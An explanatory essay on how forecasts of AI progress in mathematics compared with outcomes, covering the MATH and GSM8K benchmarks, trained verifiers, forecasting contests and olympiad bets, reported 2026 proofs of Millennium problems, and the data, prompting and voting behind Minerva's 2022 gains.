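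Later that year, Cobbe and colleagues got the opposite result with a larger model and easier problems. Their fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model solved 20.6% of a set of grade-school math problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. So whether written steps help depends on the model and the problems. The experiments on MATH had tested written steps only under conditions where they were least likely to help.

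### Mathematical data was worth a 130-fold increase in size

One result in the MATH paper was evidence against this conclusion, because practice material made up for a 130-fold difference in model size. Hendrycks and colleagues had built a training set called AMPS from over 100,000 problems on the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million that they generated with the mathematics program Mathematica. At 23 gigabytes, it was larger than the 16 gigabytes of text used to train BERT, a 2018 language model. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters that trained on AMPS before fine-tuning scored 5.4%, while a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters that was only fine-tuned scored 5.2%.

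There are reasons not to rely too heavily on that number. Both scores are close to zero, and the paper's main table lists the larger model at 5.6% instead of 5.2%. The comparison also mixes two families of model. The GPT-2 models in this study read numbers one digit at a time, whereas GPT-3 split them inconsistently, which made arithmetic harder. Adding more mathematical text didn't always help. A 0.3-billion-parameter model scored 6.0% when trained on both AMPS and questions and answers from the website Math StackExchange, compared with 6.2% when trained on AMPS alone.

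Even so, if the right data could help as much as a hundredfold increase in model size, a forecast that held the data fixed left out something important. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.04 billion parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2. The model was trained from scratch on 237 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, including many worked solutions. Straight after pretraining, it solved 60.7% of MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH test problems. Its network design and training methods were also new, so the gain isn't due to data alone. But it beat the 40% target with about 10²⁶ times fewer parameters than the extrapolation predicted.

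### Grade-school problems and trained verifiers

MATH was so hard for the models at the time that progress on it was difficult to measure. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI therefore paid people to write an easier dataset, GSM8K, with about 8,500 grade-school word problems and their solutions. They kept about 1,000 of the problems for testing. The problems take two to eight steps and need only basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. That makes 96 cookies, so each person gets 6.

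The writers had to avoid reusing templates, so a model couldn't succeed by learning one pattern and changing the numbers. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded any problem where the answers disagreed. The models even had a calculator. When a model wrote an expression in a special format, a program filled in the result.

The models still did badly. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that if accuracy kept rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. Starting from the 6-billion-parameter model's 20.6%, that implies a gain of roughly 9.5 points per tenfold increase, over seven times the gain on MATH. They also thought that GPT-3 would need at least 100 times more training problems to reach 80%.

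Their alternative was to have a model write many solutions and then pick the best. This requires some way to recognise a good solution, and a model's own confidence was not much use. On MATH, when Hendrycks and colleagues compared a right and a wrong answer from the largest GPT-2 model, the right one had the higher confidence only 69% of the time, where 50% would be chance. So Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate model, a verifier, to judge solutions:

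1. They fine-tuned one model, the generator, on the training problems.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. The verifier trained on these marked solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

For each test problem, the generator produced 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. A generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so the gain was about the same as from a 30-fold increase in model size.

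If the computation needed to process a token is proportional to the number of parameters, writing 100 solutions and checking them all takes about seven times as much computation per problem as one attempt by the larger model. But this extra computation comes when the model answers, and a 6-billion-parameter model takes far less computation to train. Neither extrapolation in parameters accounted for the option of training a smaller model and using more computation per answer.

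Verifiers also had limits. With a small training set they did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because they memorised the right answers. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. A large generator with a small verifier did better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often relied on rough cues. A verifier can't help if all 100 solutions to a problem are wrong, so the method could help less on MATH, where correct solutions were rare.

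OpenAI reported that its best system solved 55% of a set of test problems. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same problems. Mark Chen, one of the researchers, told Mint five years later that he remembered "jumping up and down" at the result.

### How all-or-nothing scoring hides progress

Both benchmarks score answers all or nothing, which can hide steady improvement, as in the earlier example of 20-step problems. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), showed how a smooth scaling law for loss can produce this pattern. Suppose that a model's loss per token follows the power law (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is then e^(−loss). If an answer needs T correct tokens and errors are independent, the formula for accuracy is:

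accuracy ≈ e^(−T × (N/c)^α)

The table applies this formula to an imaginary family of models. The answer has 30 tokens, the smallest model has a loss of 0.3 nats per token, and α is −0.25.

| Parameters | Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 74% | 7.8 | 0.01% |
| 10⁹ | 84% | 4.7 | 0.6% |
| 10¹⁰ | 91% | 2.7 | 5.8% |
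| 10¹¹ | 95% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 10¹² | 97% | 0.9 | 41% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by about 40% at every step. Reaching 40% accuracy takes 10¹² parameters in this example, but a researcher who saw only the first two accuracy scores and drew a straight line through them would predict about 10⁷².

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When a single wrong digit made the whole answer wrong, accuracy on the longer answers stayed near zero and then jumped as model size increased. They also scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

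Some sudden improvements remain even when researchers change the measure. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already reported three tasks on which the jump remained under measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that BLEU itself can drop sharply when the error rate rises only slightly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides stronger evidence. It tracked the probability that models gave to the correct choice on two multiple-choice exams. This measure is continuous, but it still began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that all jumps come from the choice of measure.

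Their argument also fits MATH less well than addition. Many MATH answers are only a few tokens long, so a model that answers immediately has few visible tokens to get wrong. It still has to do the intermediate steps internally, and if every step must succeed, the probabilities multiply in the same way. But the 2021 scores don't measure those steps.

The formula above suggests a better curve. Taking logarithms shows that −ln(accuracy) should follow a power law in the number of parameters. Krajewski and colleagues found that this form worked well with training computation in place of parameters. When they predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K.

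For the GPT-2 models on MATH, −ln(accuracy) fell from 2.92 to 2.67 over the 15-fold increase in size. At 40% accuracy it would be 0.92. A power law through the two GPT-2 values reaches 40% at about 3 × 10²³ parameters instead of 10³⁵. This removes more than 11 of the 26 tenfold increases in the forecast, but the model would still be about two trillion times the size of GPT-3. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't be the main reason the forecast failed. Larger errors came from assuming that the models' training data and way of answering would stay the same.

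## How did forecasts of progress in mathematics compare with what happened?

Most forecasts of AI progress in mathematics were too low, and some were far too low. In 2021 professional forecasters expected a score just above 50% on MATH by 2025, which was much faster progress than the 10³⁵-parameter calculation implied, but a Google model passed 50% in June 2022. Later forecasts about olympiad medals and the Riemann hypothesis mostly underestimated progress too. But some forecasts were accurate, and others predicted much faster progress than occurred.

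### The contest on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had built MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would have achieved on it by 30 June in each of the next four years. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasting platform Hypermind recruited professional forecasters, who gave a probability distribution for each date and competed for a $5,000 prize pool under rules designed to reward honest probabilities.

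| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% (already by January 2025) |

The January figure comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which settled a question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, at 94.8%.

Steinhardt had thought the forecasters were too optimistic. He wrote in 2021 that his own range for 2025 might not have included 50%. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

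Google published its score of 50.3% on the day the first question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Forecasting a record score one year ahead therefore partly means predicting when somebody will publish. But the timing can't explain the miss, since the score had almost reached the 2025 forecast three years early.

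Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. They gave only about a one in four chance that the score in 2026, four years after the 50.3% result, would be any higher.

The Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where scores reached 68% in June 2022 and they had expected 57%. They also somewhat underestimated progress in video recognition, but slightly overestimated how quickly image classifiers would become resistant to deliberately misleading pictures.

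### Better forecasts in the second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast of MATH accuracy for June 2023. The actual result was 69.6%, from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. This was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The Metaculus crowd gave a similar forecast. Hypermind's forecasters also did well on MATH this time, giving a fairly narrow range that contained the result, but their MMLU forecast was again far off.

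Steinhardt also published his reasoning, which was less accurate than his forecast. He listed several possible sources of improvement and expected only some of them to arrive within the year, but most did. He forgot that a larger model would probably also have more pretraining data, which should have made his forecast too low. He also forgot that the next record-holder might have less specialised training than the last one, which should have made his forecast too high. The GPT-4 version trained on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text after pretraining, compared with 26 billion for Google's model.

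The official score also depended on the detailed rules. A method for choosing among many solutions would have added about 10 points, but it used training data that the rules did not allow. Soon after the question closed, GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a program that runs code, but that wouldn't have counted either, because the contest was based on the assumption that models would have no calculator.

### Experts and superforecasters

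The largest comparison between different kinds of forecaster comes from a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. Its 169 participants included experts in the subject of the questions and superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

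| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Steinhardt thought the AI experts may have done better than the superforecasters on MATH at first simply because they had already heard of the score Google had just published. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, barely above that score. They raised their forecasts considerably by the final stage, in about October. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own.

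Across the 38 questions that had resolved, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, so their errors on AI did not come from a habit of underestimating all technology.

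### Olympiad medals

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems with full proofs. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, discussed whether an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance of gold and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

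Christiano thought an AI was more likely to win gold at the IMO than to solve the hardest problem, because an IMO paper can happen to suit machines. Some geometry problems and inequalities that require insight from people can be solved by brute calculation, and an AI with four attempts might get one favorable paper. The hardest problems, particularly those that fit no standard method, seemed to him very difficult for machines.

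In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model achieved a gold-level score on the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI said the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). But no AI solved that year's sixth problem, usually the hardest, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

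Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though one result is weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. He gave the outcome twice the probability Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust him twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the same reasoning would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so readers could reasonably change their minds less than this. The deadline was also somewhat ambiguous. Christiano explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest, while earlier remarks on both sides had referred to the end of 2025.

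Other people were more confident, and they were right. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager made when GPT-4 was the leading model. By 2025 the Metaculus crowd was close too. A forecast shown beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave January 2026 as the date when a publicly available model would win gold, about six months after an unreleased OpenAI model did.

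In January 2026 a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's olympiad. Several systems got perfect scores in July. The post gave only about a 20% chance that, by the end of the year, AI would write from scratch a paper fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. The blog's author judged that progress had in effect outpaced the second forecast, though some readers doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the papers.

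### A forecast that was almost exactly right

The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. This benchmark has several hundred problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, with answers a program can check. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, reviewed predictions from 421 people who had answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Of those who gave an 80% confidence range, 76.5% gave one that contained the score, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

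The overall median forecast of 40% was so accurate partly because it combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model. The best score had been 2% when the survey opened. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score already exceeded the earlier respondents' median for the end of 2025, a year ahead of time. According to Epoch AI, the median before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high.

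Epoch AI's reviewer was also too optimistic. In May 2025 the reviewer expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The reviewer later blamed the error partly on reading too much into o3's jump and partly on treating the difficulty levels as a guide to which problems AI could solve.

### Research and the Millennium Prize Problems

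Mathematicians often expected AI to take longer to do well in research than it had taken in competitions. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers as good as the best few of 2025, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he was at least 75% confident. Less than a year later he wrote that he expected to lose (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026).

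After the olympiad result in July 2025, Litt had also asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. But he allowed that some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, before AI was applied to them. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030 and by 2040. The median answers were about 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, although a quarter of the experts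 gave 30% or less for 2040.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result with Tristan Buckmaster and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude.

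Hardly anyone predicted when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus forecast was about 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He also reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested "maybe 2050". When asked whether an effort of this kind would succeed within 40 days, Claude gave a probability of 0.05%.

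The Metaculus dates make the surprise look a little larger than it was, because they are medians of very wide distributions that did not rule out the 2020s. In a forecast shown beside casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*, the median for the Riemann hypothesis was April 2044, but forecasters gave about a 25% chance to a date before mid-2030. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median for a Millennium problem was December 2035, but forecasters gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030.

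Tao's broader forecast was much more accurate. In 2025 he told Live Science that within a few years AI would work through thousands of conjectures and settle some high-profile ones (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*). By late November 2026, AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems in about three months, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

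Some predictions about the Millennium problems were too bold. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor lists one that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve such a problem in 2025, but none did. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, the crowd rightly gave only a 1% chance of an AI solution before July 2025. Most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor checked overestimated AI, but Taylor notes that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to make striking short-term predictions.

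The same selection makes successful predictions look better than they should. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet Litt $200 at even odds that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won. With enough people guessing, someone will also get the date right. An online story from July 2026 gave it as 21 November, the day the proof passed its independent checks, but in the same story AI overturned Gödel's theorems the following February.

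Some forecasts have not been officially resolved because the questions depended on the prize rules. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, gave the Millennium question a probability of 40% by 2030, twice the panel's median, but only 2% by 2027. He explains in Reynolds, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, that the Clay Institute requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance before it counts a problem as solved, so no proof from 2026 can count before 2028. The institute's president says it has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann proof, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Mayland's 2% may therefore turn out to be an excellent forecast of the official decision even if it is a poor guide to what AI could do.

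### Why the misses were so large

The worst benchmark forecasts, like the 10³⁵ extrapolation, started from scores close to zero (6.9% on MATH and 2% on FrontierMath). Forecasts improved once scores were high enough for researchers to see which changes helped. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed after publication. The reader's example was LAMBADA, a word-prediction test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This is a single example chosen with hindsight, but it shows that a low score had jumped this way before.

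Forecasters also failed to allow for several improvements arriving together. In the first forecast year, Google's 2022 system combined a larger model, more mathematical training text, written steps and majority voting (taking the most common answer from many attempts). Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four changes multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.92. One change would then raise a score of 6.9% to 12.5%, two to 21%, three to 34% and all four to 50%. The 2021 forecasts for successive years were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, roughly what one such change per year would produce.

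The forecasters were overconfident, but Hypermind's interface also made their forecasts look worse. It limited how wide a distribution they could enter, so they could not put much probability on extreme outcomes. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought it 90% likely that the 2022 score would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Samotsvety used software with no such restriction and still gave too little weight to rapid progress.

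None of this fully explains why forecasts missed on the Riemann hypothesis, which had no score to extrapolate. Benchmark scores can rise gradually because models solve the easier problems first, but a single conjecture stays open until someone proves it. The best warning was progress on related problems. On 6 October, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime.

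### Using the record now

This history justifies wider ranges for forecasts in mathematics, particularly when an AI's current score is near zero. It is a weaker reason to move every predicted date earlier by a fixed amount. Many of the misses had the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they were not independent. Forecasters also sometimes overcorrected after a big jump, as they did after o3.

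Applying the correction to other subjects is also risky. When Planned Obsolescence scored its January forecasts in August 2026, progress in mathematics was well ahead of them, but progress in organising events and making videos was roughly on schedule. Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy so far and estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100.

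The next big test may be P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In the week after the Riemann proof, the chance of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on a real-money prediction market. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

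## What raised accuracy from 7% to 50% in 2022?

Minerva, the Google model that scored 50.3% on MATH in June 2022, was an ordinary transformer. It had the same design as PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that solved only 8.8% of the same problems. Minerva did better because it had also trained on mathematical text with the formulas intact, and because it attempted each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer. Both models wrote out their steps, using a prompting method that Google researchers had published in January. Making the model bigger also helped, but mostly when combined with the other changes.

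### Written steps

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gives a model a few problems with worked solutions, followed by a new problem, and the model continues in the same style. This takes no extra training. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the sample problems came with only their answers. After the steps were added to the samples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

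They wrote eight sample solutions and tried them on GSM8K, OpenAI's grade-school word problems, with PaLM models of three sizes.

| PaLM parameters | Answer only | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

OpenAI's models showed the same pattern. Written steps lowered accuracy from 4.0% to 2.4% in the model with about 6.7 billion parameters and raised it from 15.6% to 46.9% in the one with about 175 billion. The smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. This fits the 2021 finding that written solutions made GPT-2 less accurate on MATH, since the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters. Size seems to matter less when a model has trained on written steps, since the 6-billion-parameter model that Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned in 2021 gained a lot from them.

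A model that writes more tokens does more computation before it answers. To test whether this alone explained the gain from writing out steps, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots as long as the equation needed for the problem. Both the dots and writing the steps after the answer gave almost no improvement over answering at once. Writing only an equation helped on problems with one or two steps, but not much on GSM8K. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA, another Google model, wrote the equation 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. This is the wrong equation, and LaMDA also miscalculated it. The left side equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. With steps in words, LaMDA worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second half and 9 in total.

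The largest PaLM model also understood the problems better. Asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion-parameter model converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8. Arithmetic errors mattered less by then, since a calculator raised the largest model's score only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

### Voting on the answer

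Two months later, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single solution with a majority vote among 40 solutions to each problem. The model picked tokens partly at random so that the solutions differed. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. OpenAI's best system from 2021, which needed a trained verifier, had reached 55%.

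Voting works because correct solutions end in the same answer, while wrong ones tend to end in different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this can help even a model that is right only 30% of the time. If no single wrong answer turns up in more than 5% of that model's solutions, the right answer would win a vote over 40 solutions more than 95% of the time. But if one mistake leads to the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer would win only about 20% of the time, and adding more solutions would lower that chance further.

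Weaker models gained less. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions that PaLM rated as more probable, after adjusting for length. The score was 74.1%, almost the same as with equal votes, because PaLM gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

### Text that kept its formulas

Developers take most of their training text from web pages and use programs to strip out menus, adverts and layout codes. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explain in *Minerva* that this standard cleaning often removes symbols and formatting that formulas need. A sentence like "Since x² = 49, x must be 7 or −7" can lose everything except "Since", "must be" and "or". A model trained on many such pages gets practice predicting the words around a calculation but not the calculation itself.

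*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, by Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, describes how they trained Minerva. They collected web pages whose formulas use MathJax, a common tool for displaying mathematics in a browser, and cleaned them in a way that kept the notation. These pages supplied 17.5 billion tokens, and arXiv papers supplied another 21 billion. Starting from the already trained PaLM models, they continued next-token training on a mixture of 47.5% web pages, 47.5% papers and 5% general text from PaLM's original data.

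Minerva was never trained specifically on MATH's 7,500 practice problems, although its prompt included four of them with solutions. When Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the practice problems, PaLM improved significantly but Minerva did not. Perhaps Minerva had already learned from the mathematical text whatever it could have learned from the practice problems.

We can't tell from Minerva's scores alone whether keeping the formulas intact mattered or whether any extra mathematics would have helped as much. Later experiments suggest that it did matter. *MegaMath* (2025), which introduced another large collection of mathematical web pages, reports that common extraction tools still damage or omit equations. In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) took the addresses of pages in MegaMath and other earlier collections and extracted the text again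 from the original pages. They used a text-only browser that preserves equations, then had a language model remove clutter and put all formulas into one notation.

They compared the collections by training an 8-billion-parameter model further, with each collection in turn making up 30% of the mixture. After 300 billion tokens, the model scored 44.2% on MATH with the new collection, 34.6% with FineMath, an earlier collection, and 31.6% with MegaMath's web collection, which is about twice as large as the new one. On GSM8K, the gain over FineMath was only 0.6 points. Grade-school word problems contain hardly any formulas, so you would expect a small gain there if the formulas matter. But the new process also corrected typing errors and selected pages differently, so the formulas may not explain the whole gain.

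### Separating size, data and voting

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested PaLM and Minerva on MATH at three sizes.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote | Minerva's extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 164 billion tokens |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 109 billion tokens |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 26 billion tokens |

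Increasing PaLM's size alone raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 8.8%. The extra training added 12.6 percentage points for the smallest model, 23.2 for the middle one and 24.8 for the largest. Voting added another 11.3, 15.8 and 16.7 points. Even with one solution per problem, the smallest Minerva model beat the largest PaLM, which has about 60 times as many parameters.

The largest model gained the most points from mathematical text, even though it was trained on far less of it. It was trained on 26 billion tokens, less than two thirds of the collection, while the smallest model went through the whole collection about four times. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe the largest model as "highly undertrained" compared with the others, so 33.6% probably understates what a model of that size could have achieved.

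Because the changes interact, the number of points each one adds depends on their order. Going from the smallest PaLM to the largest Minerva, still with one solution per problem, raises the score by 32.1 points. If you enlarge the model first, size adds 7.3 points and the mathematical text adds 24.8. If you add the text first, it adds 12.6 points and size adds 19.5. The text therefore adds more points to the largest model's score than to the smallest's, but it multiplies the smallest model's score by 9.4 and the largest's by only 3.8.

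All these models wrote out their steps, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the 50.3% depended on chain of thought. There is also no score for PaLM with voting on MATH. There is one for GSM8K, where voting raised the largest PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, while training on mathematical text raised it only to 58.8%. Both changes together raised it to 78.5%. So for the largest model, voting helped more than the training data on grade-school problems, but less on competition problems.

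### The 2021 extrapolation, one year later

PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH, slightly below the 10.2% that the 2021 trend implied for a model of its size. That trend was a gain of 1.28 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and PaLM has 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, which scored 6.9%. The comparison is a little unfair to PaLM, because the GPT-2 models had been trained on mathematics and on MATH's practice problems. Still, it gives no sign that increasing model size alone would soon solve the benchmark.

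Repeating the 2021 calculation with PaLM's own scores gives a less extreme number:

- Accuracy rose by 8.8 − 1.5 = 7.3 points between the smallest and largest models.
- Their sizes differ by a factor of about 63, or 1.80 tenfold steps, so each step added about 4.1 points.
- Going from 8.8% to 50% takes another 41.2 points, or about 10 steps.
- Multiplying 540 billion parameters by 10¹⁰ gives roughly 10²².

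A straight line is a poor choice for scores this low, as the GPT-2 results showed. If −ln(accuracy) follows a power law instead, PaLM would reach 50% at about 7 × 10¹⁵ parameters, or 13,000 times its actual size. The middle model scored 4.4%, which is about equally far from the power law's prediction of 3.9% and the straight line's 5.0%, so its score doesn't show which curve is better. Both curves require a model far larger than any Google could have trained in 2022, so Minerva did not refute the pessimism about relying on size alone.

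The other changes raised accuracy at a given model size. Minerva's single-solution scores started much higher and rose by about 10.9 points with each tenfold increase in size. A straight line through the scores of the smallest and largest Minerva models reaches 50% at about 18 trillion parameters, only 32 times the size of the largest. Voting raised that model's accuracy the rest of the way to 50% without increasing its size.

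In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare such changes by asking how much more training computation would have given the same improvement. They estimate that chain-of-thought prompting was worth more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks. On mathematics benchmarks, Minerva's data was worth more than a 67-fold increase, and data and voting together were worth more than a 2,000-fold increase. They estimate that the data added only about 10% to the computation used in training, but that voting required more than 64 times as much computation for each answer on these benchmarks. They worked out these figures, which are mostly lower bounds, from published results, and say they don't have high confidence in any single one.

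### Memorisation and faulty reasoning

Some MATH problems are on the web with their solutions, so Minerva might have seen them in training. To check, Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had answered correctly with the largest share of votes, since memorised answers would probably be consistent. They then searched the mathematical web pages for similar text and read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

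They also rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved, changing either the wording or the numbers, and its accuracy on the new versions was similar. They then compared the model's solutions with the official ones. Only 160 of the 5,000 test problems had even one close match among the model's 256 attempts, and the matching solutions were mostly short. Leaving out the attempts that most resembled the official solutions hardly changed the accuracy of the vote.

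These tests make it unlikely that memorised solutions explain most of the score, but they are not conclusive. Twenty rewritten problems is a small sample, and the search did not cover the text from PaLM's original training. Results on Poland's national mathematics exam, which about 270,000 students took in May 2022, are some further evidence against memorisation. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 57%, the same as the national average in 2021, and the largest model scored 65%.

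Minerva relied on memorised facts. One exam problem gave the variance of the first n whole numbers as 10 and asked for n. The model wrote down the general formula, (n² − 1)/12, without deriving it, and correctly found that n = 11. Lewkowycz and colleagues think such recall was crucial to the model's solutions. Recall gives the model an advantage over a student who has to derive the formula, but the model still has to select the right formula and use it correctly.

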